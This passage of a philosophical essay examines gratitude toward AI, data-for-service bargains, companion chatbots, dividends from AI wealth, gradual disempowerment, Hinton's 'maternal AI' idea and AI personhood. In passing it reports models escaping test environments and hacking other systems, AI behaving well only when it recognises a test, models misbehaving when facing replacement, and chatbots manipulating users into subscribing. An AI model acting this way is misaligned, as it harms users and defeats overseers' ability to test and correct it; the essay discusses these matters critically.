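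Both groups were thinking about the same computers, but a few sentences made one group more grateful. This shows that the feeling depends little on the facts about the machine, so it isn't good evidence that computers have intentions, just as it wouldn't be for an ocean current. The experiments may exaggerate the effect, since someone who has just read that computers might have free will can guess what the researchers hope to hear. But companies can describe their products in the same way, and far more often. Chang suggests that human names such as Siri and Alexa already encourage attachment, though he doesn't think these bonds are always harmful.

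Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gratitude to robot promotes prosocial behavior*, report three studies with a total of 582 participants. In the first, gratitude to a robot that had helped made people more helpful to that robot and to other robots. In the second, it made them more helpful to the robot that had helped and to people. In the third, a field experiment, a robot's help made people more helpful to that robot and to other people, but not to other robots. The effect on other robots is therefore doubtful, but the effect on people appeared in both studies that tested it.

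So gratitude can do good even when it has no fitting object. If the man with the fever is kinder to his neighbours the next day because he feels grateful to a chatbot, they gain whether or not the chatbot meant him well. But his feeling is a poor guide to what he owes. He could also make the opposite mistake and feel no gratitude to the woman on the forum because he has never heard of her.

### The Maussian bargain

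A company can profit when people feel more grateful than they have reason to be. Fourcade and Kluttz use the term "Maussian bargain" for an arrangement in which a company gives away a digital service and gets data in return. In the exchanges Mauss described, the receiver made a return later, by a separate act, whereas a user of a free service makes one automatically every time he searches or posts. No one puts a price on what he gives, so he may not notice that he has given anything, and there is no point at which he has given enough. He can refuse the service, but that may cut him off from his friends if they have all joined. When he shares a photograph, he seems to be giving it only to his friends, but the company gets it too.

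Some companies are open about the exchange. One founder told Fourcade and Kluttz that his free database of contact details was a "give-to-get model", in which users had to supply information to receive any. People can also give away other people's data. About 270,000 people installed a personality test on Facebook, and its developer obtained data on as many as 87 million people through their connections. That data was later used in political marketing.

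Fourcade and Kluttz base their account on 23 interviews, mostly with people who build or criticise such services around San Francisco, on more than 55 hours at industry and academic events, and on companies' published terms. This is good evidence of how companies think about free services, but it doesn't show that users feel obliged to hand over data, and perhaps most never think about it. A user who feels no gratitude gives up just as much data as one who does, so the gift may mainly persuade him to sign up and discourage complaints afterwards. Another founder replied, "Hey dilbag, you're getting it for free!" when the researchers asked him about harvesting personal data.

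A chatbot can create the feeling of obligation that was missing. Earp and colleagues say that users of commercial AI systems give money, data and attention, and that the data may be worth more to the provider than users would think fair if they knew. They also warn that a system's behavior may make users feel they should return its help, though it has no welfare to improve and whatever they return goes to the provider. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely man that it loved their talk and hopes he can afford to keep his subscription. If he renews it as a present for a friend, the chatbot will not benefit.

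A small effect of this kind could be worth a lot. If a company has a million free users and a warmer closing message raises the share who subscribe from 2 to 2.5 per cent, it gains 5,000 subscribers. At $20 a month, they bring in $1.2 million a year. Nobody has to plan to exploit users for this to happen. The company could test a dozen messages and keep the one that brings in the most subscribers without asking why it works.

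A diner knows that a smiling waiter is at work and can see the bill, which weakens any defence of AI companions that compares them to friendly service or free samples. Earp and colleagues describe a dilemma for companies that sell AI friendship. If they keep reminding users that the companion doesn't care, users may be disappointed. If they don't, users may confide more than they otherwise would, because they believe that it has their interests at heart. A company that earns more when users confide or subscribe has a reason to make the reminders easy to miss. The problem is smaller for people who run a freely available model on their own computer. They may be just as wrong about whether it likes them, but nobody profits from the mistake, and no provider need be collecting what they say.

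## How people could live with an AI that gives far more than it receives

A lonely man who renews his subscription to please a chatbot could cancel it, but he would find it much harder to give up an AI that supplied his medicine and income.

Imagine a country of ten million adults where one AI system does most of the medical work, scientific research and paid labour. One company owns it. The AI's robots maintain the power stations and chip factories it depends on, so it needs almost nothing from people. Nobody knows whether it feels anything. Ana, a former nurse, lives on a monthly payment funded by what the AI produces. When her kidneys failed at fifty, the AI grew her a new one from her own cells, so no colleague had to donate one. She will never be able to do anything comparable for the AI.

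For this relationship to be healthy, Ana should not have to flatter the AI or its owners, or give up her judgement to please them. They should not treat her as incapable when they help her. She should be able to refuse a treatment without losing her income, and to criticise the AI without losing her treatment. Neither the AI nor the company should gain a right to direct her because of what they have given. She also needs things worth doing, and people she can give something to. Comfort alone isn't enough, since a slave with a kind master may be comfortable and still live at his mercy.

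### Whether the AI is only a tool

Some people would say that Ana has no more of a relationship with the AI than with a water pump. In "AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values," a 2024 interview in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said that tools have no values of their own, only human ones. She therefore thinks the people who develop and govern AI are responsible for it and should ask whether it adds to human dignity or harms it.

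If Li is right that the AI is a tool, Ana would be mistaken to feel grateful to it, and nobody could owe it anything. But the other conditions would still matter, because a firm that owned the only pump in a desert could make everyone servile even if nobody believed the pump had feelings. The main difference is that Ana should worry about the AI's owner rather than the AI.

It is less clear that the AI in her country is a tool. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that Li told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026 that AI is a powerful tool, which does harm if people don't wield it in the right way. Shortly before the conference, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems. Nobody had wielded those models against the systems they attacked. Li could answer that a car with failed brakes is still a car. That is fair, but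 people who rely on an AI for everything need to know that it can be stopped, and calling it a tool doesn't settle that.

### Dividends from what the AI produces

Ana has a reason to keep the company happy if her payment depends on its generosity, but she can collect the payment without thanking anyone if it is a rightful share, like the cash grants Ferguson described.

Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident an equal annual dividend from a fund built with oil money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a version for AI in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, and adult citizens would receive them in equal portions, along with money from a tax on land. Anthropic's list of policy ideas from October 2025 included national wealth funds with stakes in AI. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for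 the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings.

Suppose Ana's country adopted Altman's rule on shares and everyone kept what they received. Citizens would own about 22 per cent of the company after ten years (1 − 0.975¹⁰) and a majority after twenty-eight. If the company paid out $1 trillion a year, each adult would get about $22,000 in the tenth year. But many people, particularly those with debts, would sell their shares. A public fund could forbid sales, though officials would then control the shares' votes. A tax on the company could finance the same payments without giving citizens any say in how the company ran the AI.

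Ana could claim a share as a contributor, since the notes she wrote as a nurse may have helped train the system. Many other people contributed nothing similar, so a dividend for everyone has to be based mainly on membership of the country. She could use either argument to answer the company's directors if they say that people who owe them their kidneys shouldn't vote to break up the company.

Whoever pays a dividend can also cut it. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI would make this weakness much worse. A government funded by taxes needs its citizens to be productive and to cooperate. If it distributes wealth from AI instead, it no longer needs their taxes. The payments would protect people from the market, but they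 would also make people more dependent on the state just when it has less reason to listen to them.

Owning shares directly may not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. So a dividend would spare Ana the humiliation of asking for money, but she also needs some way to make sure it keeps coming.

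### What happens when nobody needs people's work

At present people can put pressure on companies and governments partly because both need them. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60 per cent of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies therefore have to hire people and please them as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse his orders. This pressure works even when the powerful are not kind. If AI replaces the workers, officials and guards, people may keep their votes but become much easier to ignore. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

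When Ana was a nurse, she and her colleagues could strike. If they did so now, hardly anyone would notice. Kulveit and colleagues would call her situation relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever while more and more of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to get even land, energy and food, because AI-run businesses could outbid them. This could happen without any AI plotting it, because firms and governments that leave more decisions to AI may do better than those that don't.

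This argument may overstate the importance of need. Democracies pay pensions to people who will never work again, and Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. However, pensioners have votes and working children, and Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still needs its people's labour. Norway's example suggests that good institutions can survive when a state comes to depend somewhat less on its people, if people build them first. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. That is a reason to doubt that Ana's country will ever exist, but it doesn't address her situation if the country does come to exist.

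Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to preserve human influence. Governments could measure how many major corporate decisions AI makes, require people to oversee critical ones, and tax AI revenue. Researchers could develop faster democratic processes and AI delegates that argue faithfully for people's interests. But Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. Every limit means giving up something valuable, so someone has a reason to evade it, and countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

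Ana is free to refuse the AI's treatment if a human doctor will see her, but there may be no human doctors left if everybody else relies on the AI. The country can refuse the AI only if it can keep its hospitals, farms and power grid running without it for long enough to repair or replace the AI.

A country could test whether it can manage without the AI by switching it off in one region for a week each year and publishing what went wrong. If the country once had 40,000 doctors and kept 4,000 in practice, they could treat emergencies and train others. A serious drawback is that some of their patients would get worse care than the AI would have given them. Doctors could reduce this harm by treating mainly minor conditions, or patients who had volunteered. Without such practice, people might become what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines",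 a phrase that *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) takes up.

### An AI as a mother

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, doubts that people can keep control of machines much more intelligent than themselves. He wants developers to make the machines care about people instead. In August 2025, he told a conference that we have only one model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*, he has since repeated the idea in Toronto, where he said on a slide that a maternal AI would want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential". He called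 the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

A very capable AI could rewrite its own code to remove its maternal instinct, but Hinton argued at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026 that it wouldn't want to, as ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre...?* (2026) reports. He compared it to a mother who may long to sleep while her baby cries, but wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her out of bed, because she knows the baby would suffer without it.

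This answer works only if the AI already cares a great deal, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* notes that researchers have no reliable way to ensure that. Hinton pointed out in Tenerife that an AI that recognises a test could behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. According to Balogh's *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), Hinton replied "Not really" when asked in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun.

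Balogh has tried to start on a very small scale. In one of his simulated worlds, a few people get thirsty, and a neural network can either bring them water or continue a task that earns it a reward. A second network, the mother, stops it when it proposes something harmful and trains it to judge actions by what happens to the thirsty person. After the mother leaves, a fixed rule blocks any action the network has learned to judge unacceptable if a better one is available, however large the reward. Balogh proves that scaling down the value of harmful actions would not be enough, because a large enough reward would outweigh the reduction. In one experiment, networks with the block did no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But they could not remove the block. Hinton's answer to the objection depends on whether they would choose to keep it, and Balogh has no general result about that.

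Other critics think Hinton has the wrong aim. KVIA, an American television station, reported Li's reply that this was "the wrong way to frame it" and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Boran (2026), a technology columnist, wants governance and accountability instead of what she considers a dated view of motherhood. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* objects that maternal instinct isn't an established biological fact. Hinton can accept this objection, because he only needs AI to have a lasting disposition to care, whether or not human mothers have a maternal instinct.

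Li's objection is harder to answer in Ana's case. Hinton, as quoted by Boran, prefers mothers to assistants because "you can't fire your mother", but Ana's country needs to be able to fire its AI. A baby also has very little control over its mother. Its crying brings her to the cot, but she decides whether it gets milk or medicine, and it can't refuse a vaccination. An AI could likewise attend to all of Ana's complaints and never let her decide anything.

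Good parents aim at more than this. Rousse draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who argues that a good caregiver supports the other person's growing ability to act independently. He also draws on the writer Brian Christian, who adds that carers often go against what people want now for their own good. Gopnik's point suits Ana, but Christian's is dangerous when the carer is an AI she can't dismiss, because the AI could overrule a competent woman of fifty. Rousse himself says that ethical care must respect autonomy, accountability and non-domination.

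Earp and colleagues point out that people expect different mixtures of care, exchange and hierarchy from different relationships. The parent of a small child gives orders as well as care, so modelling an AI on a mother may bring in authority along with the kindness. Ana's old job, nursing, is a better model. A nurse may know far more than her patient and do far more for him than he does for her, but he can refuse an injection or complain to somebody else about how she gave it.

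### Glad acceptance and honest complaint

Ana can do something about her position without waiting for new laws or better AI. Following Seneca, she could accept the kidney gladly, look after it, and tell the truth about the treatment. The AI can measure her blood without her help, but it needs her to say whether she would rather have two alert years or four drowsy ones. If she reports that a drug leaves her too tired to see her friends, the AI may treat her and other patients better, which would make the report worthwhile even if the AI were only a tool.

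This kind of acceptance protects her from thinking she must repay or obey the AI. But if the company controls her next treatment, she, like the surgeon's patient, needs somewhere else to complain, such as a public regulator with its own doctors and engineers.

The AI could also weaken Ana's ability to complain by helping her do it. Rousse argues that people need practice in turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words they can share and act on. His example is the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognise mistreatment at work and organise against it. If Ana asks the AI to write her complaint about the AI, she may get a better letter, but it might fail to capture what is wrong. Somebody in her country may need to invent a phrase for a wrong that nobody has described, and the AI or its owners may have no reason to look for one.

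### What people could owe the AI

Honest reports help the AI do its work, but it may not gain anything from them for itself. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that people could one day owe AI systems a share of what those systems help produce, even if the systems feel nothing. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's view that anyone who can act on fair principles, and who can form and pursue an idea of a good life, counts as a person in questions of justice. They think an AI could have both abilities without having experiences.

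Suppose such AI systems had worked alongside people and kept to the rules, but people still refused them any share until they could prove that they had feelings. The systems could then never earn a share, whatever they did or argued. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that these would not be terms of cooperation at all, and add that people can't prove their own inner experiences beyond dispute either.

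This conclusion doesn't depend on gratitude. If Ana's AI were a person in Rawls's sense, its work would be its part in a joint enterprise, and people would owe it a fair share of the proceeds without having to match the value of each new kidney.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think present systems qualify, and they expect developers would have to build the two abilities deliberately. They also doubt that Rawls's principles would fit such persons unchanged, since he assumed people are roughly equal in power and need to cooperate. Aristotle remarked that gods don't need to live in a city, and the AI in Ana's country may not need to either.

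The AI could also copy itself. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask how many votes a system should have if it can split and merge at will, and the same problem arises for dividends. Ana's $22,000 a year would fall to $11,000 if ten million copies joined the ten million adults as equal shareholders, and to about $2,200 if ninety million did. So a fair share for an AI can't be an equal share for every copy, but it might be a right to electricity and repairs, which the AI in Ana's country already has.

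Many people reject the idea of AI personhood. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that since 2022 a dozen American states have considered bills denying AI systems legal personhood. They also cite a declaration, endorsed by a wide range of organisations, that developers should not design AI systems that would deserve personhood. Someone who fully accepts the argument of *Artificial Persons* could support this part of the declaration because of it. Following that advice seems the safer course for a country that depends on its AI as heavily as Ana's does.

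Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has taken some modest steps without deciding whether its models have interests. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights (the numbers produced by training) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models, though it did not promise to act on these. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users. It also gave the model a newsletter, because the model had expressed a wish in interviews to keep sharing its reflections.

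These measures cost little, which is a good reason to take them even though nobody knows whether they benefit anyone. Anthropic also gave a safety reason, since some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. So the promise to keep old models could be useful even if the models have no interests, and their stated preferences are weak evidence that they do.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the character and conduct it wants from Claude, asks what the company and the model owe each other and leaves the question open. Anthropic commits to explaining its reasoning to Claude, developing ways for Claude to express disagreement, seeking its views on major decisions that affect it, and giving it more autonomy as trust grows. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI during the current period. The company admits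 that Claude isn't like an ordinary employee, since it can't quit, isn't paid and doesn't consent as a human does. Anthropic hopes Claude will help out of self-assured generosity, not anxious servility.

These promises depend on Anthropic's goodwill as long as Anthropic alone decides whether it has kept them, and Anthropic profits from the model's work. In Ana's country most of them would be pointless, because an AI that runs its own data centres doesn't need people to store its weights. But if people there kept the power to switch it off, they could use that power well or badly. Using it well could include explaining their reasons, giving notice and keeping a copy. If the AI has interests, this restraint might be the most valuable thing people could offer it.

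### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Even with a secure dividend and the right to complain, Ana may wonder what to do with her life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a "solved world" whose technology can do everything that people now do for practical reasons. People without paid work could still exercise, study or bring up children. Bostrom argues that many of these activities could lose their point too, for instance if a pill made people fit or a machine put knowledge into their heads, and that would be a bigger change than losing paid work. Ana's country hasn't reached this stage, but it no longer needs her to work as a nurse.

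Part of Bostrom's answer is that pleasure, beauty and interesting experiences don't depend on being useful. People can also set themselves goals, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into a hole by hitting it with a club instead of carrying it there. Some purposes might survive because people care who does a thing. If Ana's friend wants her to sing at his wedding, a robot can't take her place even if it has a better voice, so this kind of purpose best meets the condition that she should have something to give.

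Some opportunities to give will disappear, and they should. Nobody in Ana's country will again save a colleague by donating a kidney, and it would be monstrous to keep patients on dialysis so that other people could be generous. The loss of small favours may matter more, because neighbours often become friends by lending ladders and giving lifts. Rousse worries that people's capacity to care will fade if an AI arranges everything for them. He regards this capacity as a set of skills, including noticing what matters, committing without guarantees, and making and keeping promises. People lose such skills without practice. He wants designers to stop "catering" to every request and instead build AI that supports these skills.

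Bostrom's golfers suggest that people could practise on purpose. People already cook for guests even when a restaurant would cook better, and nobody thinks the dinner is pointless. But a neighbour may feel foolish lending his ladder if a drone could bring one in a minute. Rousse's advice could also turn into another kind of condescension. If the AI refused to help Ana with a tax form because the struggle would be good for her, she would be right to be angry. She should be able to choose which tasks it leaves to her.

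### Which proposals can go together

Dividends and the power to refuse support each other. Ana can't be sure of her dividend unless she has some leverage over the company and the government, and she can't afford to refuse anything without an income. Both are compatible with candour and with Ana having purposes of her own. None of these four things depends on the AI having interests, so people who regard it as a tool can support them all.

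Hinton's proposal, at least as he describes it, conflicts with the power to refuse. Fortune reports his view that the idea of human control will no longer apply once AI becomes superintelligent. According to Zhao (2025), he expects technology leaders to resist the thought that humans would be babies and not masters. If control is impossible, people are better off with an AI that cares about them. But developers can try to build an AI that both cares about people and accepts correction, so that each safeguard protects people if the other fails. If each had a one in ten chance of failing, independently, both would fail one time in a hundred. The real risk would be higher, because an AI that didn't care might also disable the means of correcting it.

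A maternal AI needn't feel anything, as long as it reliably protects people. If it does have interests, Hinton's proposal also fits badly with giving it a fair share. He wants AI systems to care more about people than about themselves, and Ana would not want anyone to bring up her daughter that way. A system like that might never claim what people owed it.

*Artificial Persons* and Anthropic's promises matter most if AI systems have interests, or at least aims of their own. In one of Bostrom's stories, a rich man leaves his fortune for the benefit of his space heater, and the trustees have to work out what could be good for a heater. People would have the same difficulty if they tried to repay a tool.

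If the AI is a person, however, people dominate it by being able to switch it off whenever they like. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) compares people to parents and recommends that they gradually reduce their control as an AI develops, and negotiate its constitution with it. That would be fairer to an artificial person, but Ana's country would be giving up control just as the AI became able to manage without people. The country would be wiser to keep the power to switch the AI off but restrict its use, for example by requiring anyone who uses it to give a public reason and preserve a copy of the AI.

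Before the country comes to depend on the AI, it should settle who owns the AI and who can stop it. While Ana is still a nurse, she and her colleagues can strike over the terms, and the government needs their taxes.
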